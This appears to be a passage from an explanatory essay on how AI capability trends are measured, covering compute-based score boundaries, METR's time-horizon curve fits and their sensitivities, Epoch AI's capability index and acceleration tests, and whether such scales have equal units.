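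This is better evidence for a logistic link than a good fit to old data, but it isn't a forecast made before the model exists, because predicting the stronger model's score on a new task requires its scores on the standard benchmarks. The result shows that accuracy on one benchmark can be calculated from accuracy on others. Predicting a future model's score would also require predicting its abilities from compute with the first equation, which works only within a model family. The tests on AI agents were also more limited than the headline claim that GPT-4's performance is predictable suggests, because they held out only the top 10% of models. These included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

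Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component mostly stands in for model size, and that the method treats measurement error as ability. In Kearns's tests, a model that separates size, ability and error predicted held-out benchmarks better. But Ruan and colleagues found that the component predicted much better than compute, which it shouldn't have done if it measured only size. An earlier study that Kearns cites found that size explained only 25% of the variance in a general ability factor. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses latent abilities, and allows for systematic differences between model families.

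### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Both of those studies used models that are several generations old, and mostly predicted typical scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimate how high scores can go at each level of compute. They use about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025, and another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, that they tested themselves. Most of these models have had post-training, which is further training after the main run and can change scores greatly with little extra compute.

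Their curve is

boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + bz)

where z is the logarithm of the base model's training compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling. They fit it so that 98% of models fall on or below it. To do this, they penalise a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below, a method known as quantile regression with a pinball loss.

Zhang and colleagues avoided fitting the highest score at each level of compute because the maximum tends to rise with the number of models people try, and a single odd result can determine it. One model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BIG-bench Hard and 48% on the hardest competition mathematics problems. The next best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate why, but such unusually high scores can come from leaked questions or training aimed at the benchmark.

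To see whether the boundary holds over time, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and tested each fit on the next period. The table shows the results averaged over six benchmarks. The coverage error is the gap between 98% and the actual share of new models on or below the boundary.

| Shape of boundary | Pinball loss on new models | Coverage error on new models |
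|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 0.0062 | 3.6 points |
| Steps, one level per range of compute | 0.0050 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve (spline) | 0.0049 | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 0.0049 | 2.2 points |

The coverage error is easy to misread as an error in accuracy. It is also a weak test, because the share of models below the boundary can't exceed 100%. A boundary set at 100% accuracy for every model would be useless, but its coverage error would be exactly 2 points, slightly lower than the S-curve's. The pinball loss does penalize a boundary that is too high. If the models averaged 40% accuracy, this boundary would have a loss of 0.012, more than twice the S-curve's.

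By that stricter measure, compute clearly helps, but the S-curve does about as well as the spline and barely better than the steps. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a straight line, and they compared the boundaries only over ranges of compute that both periods covered. The results support a boundary that rises with compute and often stays the same from one period to the next, but they are much weaker evidence that it has to be S-shaped or that it can be extended to larger models.

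How stable the boundary was depended on the benchmark. The accuracies below come from curves fitted to all the periods together.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some upward movement |
| BIG-bench Hard | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% | Clear upward movement |
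| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 42% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the coverage error stayed within two points, so between 0% and 4% of the new models beat the old boundary. A larger share beat it on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, especially between the first two periods. Post-training also adds most to a base model's score on these two benchmarks, whereas base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro. A likely explanation is that developers kept getting better at post-training, which raises mathematics scores more than knowledge scores.

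The ceiling y₀ + L therefore depends on both the test and what developers knew how to do at the time. A curve for a mathematics benchmark may level off at 60% only because nobody has yet found a better training method.

A second analysis in the same paper models the log-odds of the boundary as a function of model size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, whereas the boundary in the table is stable. The two results can differ because the second analysis holds size fixed, not compute, and developers can train a later 13-billion-parameter model on much more text. The second analysis also covers a longer period, because it includes the newer models.

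On most benchmarks, the old boundaries still lay above the best scores of the 2,400 additional models. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of compute. On an older version of the leaderboard, several boundaries rose sharply between the first two periods, and all the benchmarks had saturated by the third. MMLU was the only one where more compute still clearly raised the boundary. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older benchmarks were too easy or that their questions had leaked into training data. A stable boundary on some benchmarks in one period therefore does not show that boundaries are stable in general.

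Training compute can also stop being a useful predictor of scores among frontier models. In public data on leading models, many of them closed, GPQA scores rose with training compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not. Neither a linear nor a logistic fit to compute would help predict the next score on those two benchmarks.

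## Time horizons refitted with other curves

METR's time horizon is usually defined as the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It doesn't depend on training compute. METR shares its data on individual attempts, so other analysts have fitted many different curves to the same data.

### From pass or fail to a horizon

METR works in four steps.

1. It uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours.
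2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. Where it has no usable times, a researcher or other expert estimates the length.
3. Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

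The formula is

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where METR estimates h and β separately for each system. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of 4, and solving (h/t)^β = 4 gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or β = 0.87 in this formula. At that slope, each doubling cuts the odds of success by 45%, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

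This is a logistic link, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the fit does not use release dates. METR's exponential trend appears only when the fitted horizons are later plotted against those dates.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed or fail, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

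### The regularization mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalized steep slopes by subtracting β² from the measure of fit, a technique called regularization. This made every curve flatter than the best-fitting one. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note from METR, explains that correcting this lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

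The horizon moves because a fitted logistic curve's average prediction over the tasks must match the system's actual success rate. If a strong system passes most of the tasks, flattening its curve lowers the predictions for short tasks, so the predictions for long tasks must rise to preserve the average. This moves the 50% point to a longer task. For a weak system, flattening moves the 50% point to a shorter one.

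### Better results, shorter horizon

Slopes also explain why, in the same note, improving a model's results lowered its time horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours.

The percentages below are calculated from the 50% and 80% horizons before and after the change, taking the new 80% horizon as two hours.

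| Task length | Fitted success, real results | Fitted success, all short tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so failing one incurs a large penalty in the fit. Under the usual fitting method, a failure the curve gave a 0.1% chance is penalized ten times as much as one it gave a 50% chance. With only two parameters, the curve can reduce that penalty only by becoming flatter, which also raises its predicted success rate on long tasks. METR has no tasks over 30 hours, so it has little data to limit those predictions. Without the short failures, the curve can be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles while the 50% horizon shrinks. Opus 4.6 was the only system METR tested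 that lost much of its 50% horizon this way, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

### Other curves for the same answers

The note goes on to compare METR's curve with a range of alternatives, including these:

| Alternative | What changes |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All systems share one value of β |
| Reliability ceiling | The chance of success never exceeds 99.5% |
| Cauchy | The S-curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
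| Weibull | Failure works like death in a survival study |
| Least squares | Confident wrong predictions cost less |
| Monotone spline | A smooth, flexible curve that can only fall |
| Isotonic regression | A curve that can only fall, with no other assumption about its shape |
| Local linear regression | Straight lines fitted to tasks of similar length |

For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the methods gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard curve. The choice of method generally mattered less for other systems.

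To compare the curves on unseen data, METR hid one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to a system's results on the other tasks, and predicted its results on the hidden family. The logistic curve with a fixed slope had the lowest error on both measures. The Weibull curve, local linear regression and most of the other logistic versions did about equally well. Estimating a separate slope for each system therefore seems to add more noise than information.

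If all systems share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so an 80% trend can't independently confirm a 50% trend. Even with separate slopes, the two horizons aren't fully independent. A METR researcher who worked on the original paper explains in another METR note that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, and recommends a monotone spline to anyone with enough tasks.

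Nguyen and Fithian made a spline work by sharing it between systems. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and scored predictions for hidden task families in 12 ways. A shared-slope logistic curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of the 12. They then replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible function, f, that was the same for every system:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log t)

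The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI systems. This model had lower estimated errors than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 scores, as did a second model that also gives each task its own difficulty. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR had tried splines earlier without improving on the shared-slope logistic, probably because it fitted a separate spline to each system.

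*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) reports that isotonic regression reduced the error on held-out data by 8% on one measure and 2% on another, across 18 systems. Isotonic regression wasn't among the best methods in METR's test, which held out whole families of similar tasks. A flexible curve can look better than it is if similar tasks appear in both the fitting data and the test data. The choice of curve had little effect on the trend, since Gulyas's estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon changed only from 121 to 130 days.

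### Constant and falling risks of failure

The logistic curve doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which is that a system has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

This is called the half-life model because the probability of success halves with every additional h of task length, as in radioactive decay. It is the earlier formula pⁿ, with task length measured in minutes instead of steps.

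The Weibull model adds a parameter, k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. METR credits Gus Hamilton with fitting this curve to its horizon data.

The three curves below all have a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The logistic curve uses METR's average slope, and the Weibull curve uses k = 0.7 so that its 80% horizon is about the same.

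| | Logistic | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 2.0 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 90% horizon | 47 minutes | 91 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 3.0 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 12 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 12% | 0.1% | 3% |

The half-life model has no adjustable slope, so its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon. METR's average slope gives 20%, and the fit for Opus 4.6 gives about 10%. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a single constant risk of failure would imply.

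One possible reason is that a system that gets through the early part of a task is more likely to get through the rest. Another is that some tasks suit AI much better than others of the same length. In that case, each task could have its own constant risk, and the average risk would still appear to fall, because the easy tasks supply most of the successes at long lengths. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks fit the second explanation well but don't rule out the first.

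High-reliability horizons are very uncertain. In the table, the logistic and Weibull curves agree at 50% and 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two, even though METR found that the curves predicted hidden results about equally well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of them were faulty, success would level off at 98% and every system's 99% horizon would be zero. Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the statistical model. A Bayesian refit, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, allows difficulty to vary among tasks of the same length, which lowers 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

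### Uncertain task lengths

All of these curves treat the task lengths as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates.

Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This raises the 50% horizons of the best systems. METR tested the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. All the uncorrected values except the 12.0 are calculated from the corrected ones and METR's percentage changes.

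| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected (hours) | 50% horizon, corrected (hours) | 80% horizon, uncorrected (hours) | 80% horizon, corrected (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Fixed slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The corrected 50% horizons are much closer together, so some of the disagreement between curves seems to come from noise in the task lengths. The correction was smallest for the fixed slope, which is another reason to prefer it. But the size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. A simpler check, counting every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long, lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

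Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a person who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. No variation in the reanalysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that changes every task length by the same factor changes all the horizons by that factor and doesn't affect their growth rate. If the errors were proportionally larger for longer tasks, however, the growth rate could be wrong too.

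### A small number of long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, criticizes the measure mainly on these grounds. During 2025 the best systems had horizons of between one and four hours, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none at tasks of two to four hours, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have avoided training on for safety reasons. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

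Later results support the concern about small numbers. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 in its next suite. Even so, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to five public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. If so, strength in one kind of task added several hours to the estimate. METR calculates the 95% confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks, so the interval reflects this sensitivity. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, far wider than the range METR got by changing the curve.

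Results can also differ greatly between sets of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones. A logistic curve through the middle of those ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours, well below Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks eight months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the two organizations differ in how they choose tasks, estimate lengths and judge success.

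### Horizons calculated from accuracy alone

"How to game the METR plot" also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. As evidence, it shows that the trend still appears when horizons are calculated from each system's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, with a fixed slope of 0.7 and no information about which tasks the system passed.

Steady gains in accuracy and exponential growth in horizons describe the same results if task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale. If the lengths run from one second to 16 hours, accuracy is approximately linear in the logarithm of the horizon, and each doubling of the horizon adds about six points. One reader of the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3 scored 75%, 70% and 66%, and that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. The six-point rule gives factors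 of 1.7 and 2.7.

Even so, the trend isn't a product of the curve, because the horizons would have stopped growing under any of these methods if accuracy had stopped rising. A METR employee replied to the post by fitting straight lines instead of logistic curves, and the trend was still exponential. Another reader had done a non-parametric check, estimating the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length and keeping every length at which a 50% rate couldn't be ruled out. The confidence intervals were somewhat wider, but the trend was similar.

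The measure also requires that longer tasks be harder for AI, and accuracy alone can't show whether they are. In METR's original data, length explained 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. When a reader left out tasks of under a minute, it explained only about half. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths would reduce this figure even if the relationship stayed the same. That is true, but it also means length is a much weaker guide to difficulty within the range where recent systems differ. In a different domain, METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the systems have a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length.

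### Horizons relative to people

METR reports the length at which success falls to 50%, whatever the success rate of people at that length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) proposes to compare the two. It fits a logistic curve to METR's human attempts as well, and defines the horizon as the point where the AI curve and the human curve cross. Setting their log-odds equal gives

ln t = (β₁ ln h₁ − β₂ ln h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

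where 1 stands for the AI system and 2 for people. The human curve reaches 50% at only 98 minutes, partly because METR's participants often failed, but it is flatter than GPT-5's. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable than these people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones.

The human-relative horizon has no upper limit. As the two slopes approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. A 50% horizon can't do this unless task length stops affecting success. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon of the same systems. Claude Opus 4.5, the next point, had a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

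The post warns against taking that number literally. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40 per doubling and people had 0.38. With these rounded values, the formula gives about 240 billion minutes, but if Opus 4.5's slope were 0.41, it would give only 260 million. At that time, METR's curves also still contained the regularization mistake, which was large enough to matter because the result is so sensitive to slope.

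The human results are another weakness, because METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. On the fitted human curve, they would succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could manage 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post also fits a growth curve that reaches infinity in September 2026 with the actual human results, or in April 2027 if people could do 80% of the 16-hour tasks. Comparing AI systems with people at each length is reasonable, but when the two curves are nearly parallel, the point where they cross is too unstable to measure progress. The difference in success rates at lengths METR has tested would be more informative.

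### The November 2026 update

METR began warning in May 2026 that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

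Longer tasks should help with the problem behind the Opus 4.6 paradox, because they add data at the end of the curve where METR had the least. But they may not extend the old scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of task length, and that the relationship could be unusually flat or steep among new tasks, as it already is for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

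## Capability indices and the problem of equal units

METR can add longer tasks to its suite, but any fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. A capability index avoids this limit by combining many benchmarks, so that harder ones still measure progress after easier ones saturate. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The best ECI score rises over time in a nearly straight line, with one bend in 2024, while METR's longest horizon curves steeply upwards. The two graphs mostly show the same progress on different scales, although they look contradictory.

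### Joining the benchmarks

The index fits the logistic link σ(α(C − D)) to many benchmarks at once, where C is a system's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is that benchmark's slope. Systems that took more than one benchmark make it possible to put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose system X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and system Y scores 88%. On a harder benchmark, Y scores 27% and system Z scores 73%. If both slopes are 1, Y is 2 units above X. Y is 1 unit below the harder benchmark's difficulty and Z is 1 unit above it, so Z is 4 units above X, although X and Z never took the same test.

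In practice nobody knows the slopes, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less certain because few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think these estimates are probably too high.

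The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so both can be chosen freely, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does halving them all and doubling every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

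In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which keeps the same logistic link and gives a range of plausible values for each ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that when question difficulty is spread widely, few questions test any one level of ability, so the results are noisy.

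Ho and colleagues tried only one alternative to the logistic link, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Both links had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The straight line's error was very slightly smaller, but the logistic curve did slightly better on AIC, a standard measure of fit. The data therefore hardly distinguish the two links, although the links imply different units, especially near 0% and 100%. Combining benchmarks reduces this disagreement, because a system near the top of one benchmark is often near the middle of another.

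They also dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times. The best systems' rate of improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits, close to the original estimate of 0.55. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But every refit used the logistic link, so this check can't show whether the units are equal.

### Tests for acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether an index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as one caused by AI systems automating AI research. They simulated scores for systems whose ability started to grow twice as fast, then fitted two connected lines to the estimated abilities of the best systems. With moderate noise, the method detected the acceleration within two to three months if all systems were affected.

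The method also raised many false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when simulated progress was steady. Even if it detected every real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds of one by a factor of only 2.6. On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That increase, a factor of 1.95, was just below the preset threshold of 2.

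Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis on the index's published scale, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit has a break on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of resampled datasets, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the break is March 2023 to August 2024. An acceleration is likely, but its size and date are uncertain with so few models. The analysis didn't compare the break with a smooth exponential curve.

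Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fills that gap. It uses four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built by fitting an item response model to individual questions from several benchmarks
- a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML

Epoch AI fitted eight trends to each metric. One was a straight line, one was a line with a single bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models. The other five curved smoothly upwards, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each trend to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the trends mainly by their prediction error over the next six months.

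Three of the four metrics favored acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the results don't show what kind of acceleration took place. The split also relies on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known to treat reasoning models separately. On the fourth metric, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, is unlike the tasks developers have recently trained for, but adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

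Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, points out that METR's faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview in September. The horizons Epoch AI lists support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, reached 19 minutes in June 2024, more than twice the previous record of 8.6 minutes. But Epoch AI's two-line fit puts METR's break in October 2024.

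### Order, intervals and ratios

Whether progress accelerated also depends on the kind of scale ability is measured on. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the quantity, but zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

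Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. A rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of the trend should mean that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch doesn't claim that the ECI is a ratio scale, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a system is 15% more able than one at 130. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI matches exponential growth in the time horizon.

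The scores themselves can't establish that the intervals are equal. Let g be any increasing function and define a new ability, B = g(C). Substituting this into the link gives

score = σ(α(g⁻¹(B) − D))

where g⁻¹ undoes g. Every predicted score stays the same. In the table, one benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, and three analysts use different scales for the same AI system's successors.

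| Year | Predicted score | Ability, C | Ability, C² | Ability, √C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 27% | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 9 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 73% | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 88% | 5 | 25 | 2.24 |

Progress is steady on one scale, speeds up on another and slows down on the third. More benchmarks wouldn't show which scale is right, as long as each analyst changes the link function to match their scale.

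The usual reason for choosing C is simplicity, since every benchmark then has the same logistic curve apart from a shift and a stretch. On the C² scale, the curves are slightly lopsided, and flatter for harder benchmarks. But the index already lets each benchmark have its own slope, which accounts for most of the difference, so the choice between the scales depends on finer details of the curves' shapes. The logistic curve and the clipped straight line perform almost equally well, which suggests that current data can't resolve those details.

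Three generations of OpenAI's models show how much the choice matters. The index and METR's data use slightly different versions of GPT-3 and GPT-5.

| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Second jump divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, Ho and colleagues | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 1.6 |
| Average score on METR's tasks | 16% | 36% | 70% | 1.7 |
| METR's horizon, in minutes | 0.15 | 5.4 | 137 | 25 |
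| METR's horizon, in doublings since GPT-3 | 0 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 0.9 |

All four scales put the models in the same order, but they differ on whether the second jump was larger. Ho and colleagues note that many people were less impressed by GPT-5 than by GPT-4. That impression fits the bottom row best, though users may also have noticed the jump less because OpenAI released several models in between. The results are strangest in minutes, where one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is more than twice Opus 4.5's 289 minutes.

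### Rasch, conjoint measurement and Michell's objection

The Rasch model can give ability equal units, because a one-unit gap multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whether the two systems are weak or strong. Researchers can test this by checking whether the factor is the same across items.

In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that even the odds aren't necessary. Their theory of conjoint measurement needs only the order of the results in a table with, say, systems as rows and benchmarks as columns. One condition is that the benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every system. Another is that, for any three systems and any three benchmarks,

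if system 1 on benchmark 2 scores at least as high as system 2 on benchmark 1,

and system 2 on benchmark 3 scores at least as high as system 3 on benchmark 2,

then system 1 on benchmark 3 must score at least as high as system 3 on benchmark 1.

If scores depend only on ability minus difficulty (C − D), the condition follows from adding the two inequalities. When such conditions hold in a large and finely graded table, there is a scale on which scores depend only on C − D, and it is unique except for its zero and unit. The squared scale from the earlier example wouldn't qualify.

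The Rasch model still leaves open whether to measure ability by C or by c = e^C. The log-odds of a correct answer are C − D, so the odds are c/d, where d = e^D. Both scales give the same predictions, but steady growth in C is exponential growth in c. Likewise, steady growth in the logarithm of METR's horizon is exponential growth in the horizon itself.

The ECI doesn't meet the conditions. In Epoch AI's comparison, a system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore the harder benchmark for the first system but the easier one for the second. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML, so a point doesn't represent the same change in odds on every benchmark. Epoch AI could build an index from benchmarks with equal slopes, but it would have to discard much of its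 data.

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities, with differences that one can add and compare, when they ought to test this empirically. An ability could have ordered levels without equal units, and a model would assign it numbers either way. A good fit to a model with units is therefore weak evidence that the units exist.

Michell also found a paradox in the Rasch model, which derives the intervals on its scale from people's errors. If a test had no randomness, people would always pass the items below their ability and fail the items above it, so the results would show only how people ranked. A perfectly precise test would therefore give less information about the intervals. A defender can reply that the rate at which people make errors near the limit of their ability is a real fact about them. For AI systems, however,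 that rate depends partly on settings that users can change, such as how randomly a model chooses its words.

Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only how likely a model is to answer a certain kind of question correctly. Equal gains in the log-odds of solving competition problems may not be equal gains in the ability to do mathematical research.

### When a school scale changed the answer

This problem has affected conclusions about the gap in reading scores between black and white American pupils. In 2013, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang examined this gap from kindergarten to third grade. On the published scales of two large surveys, it grew as the children got older, which could suggest that schools were making it worse. Bond and Lang stretched and compressed the scales without changing the order of any scores. Plausible changes reversed the growth of the gap in one survey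 and greatly reduced the growth in the other.

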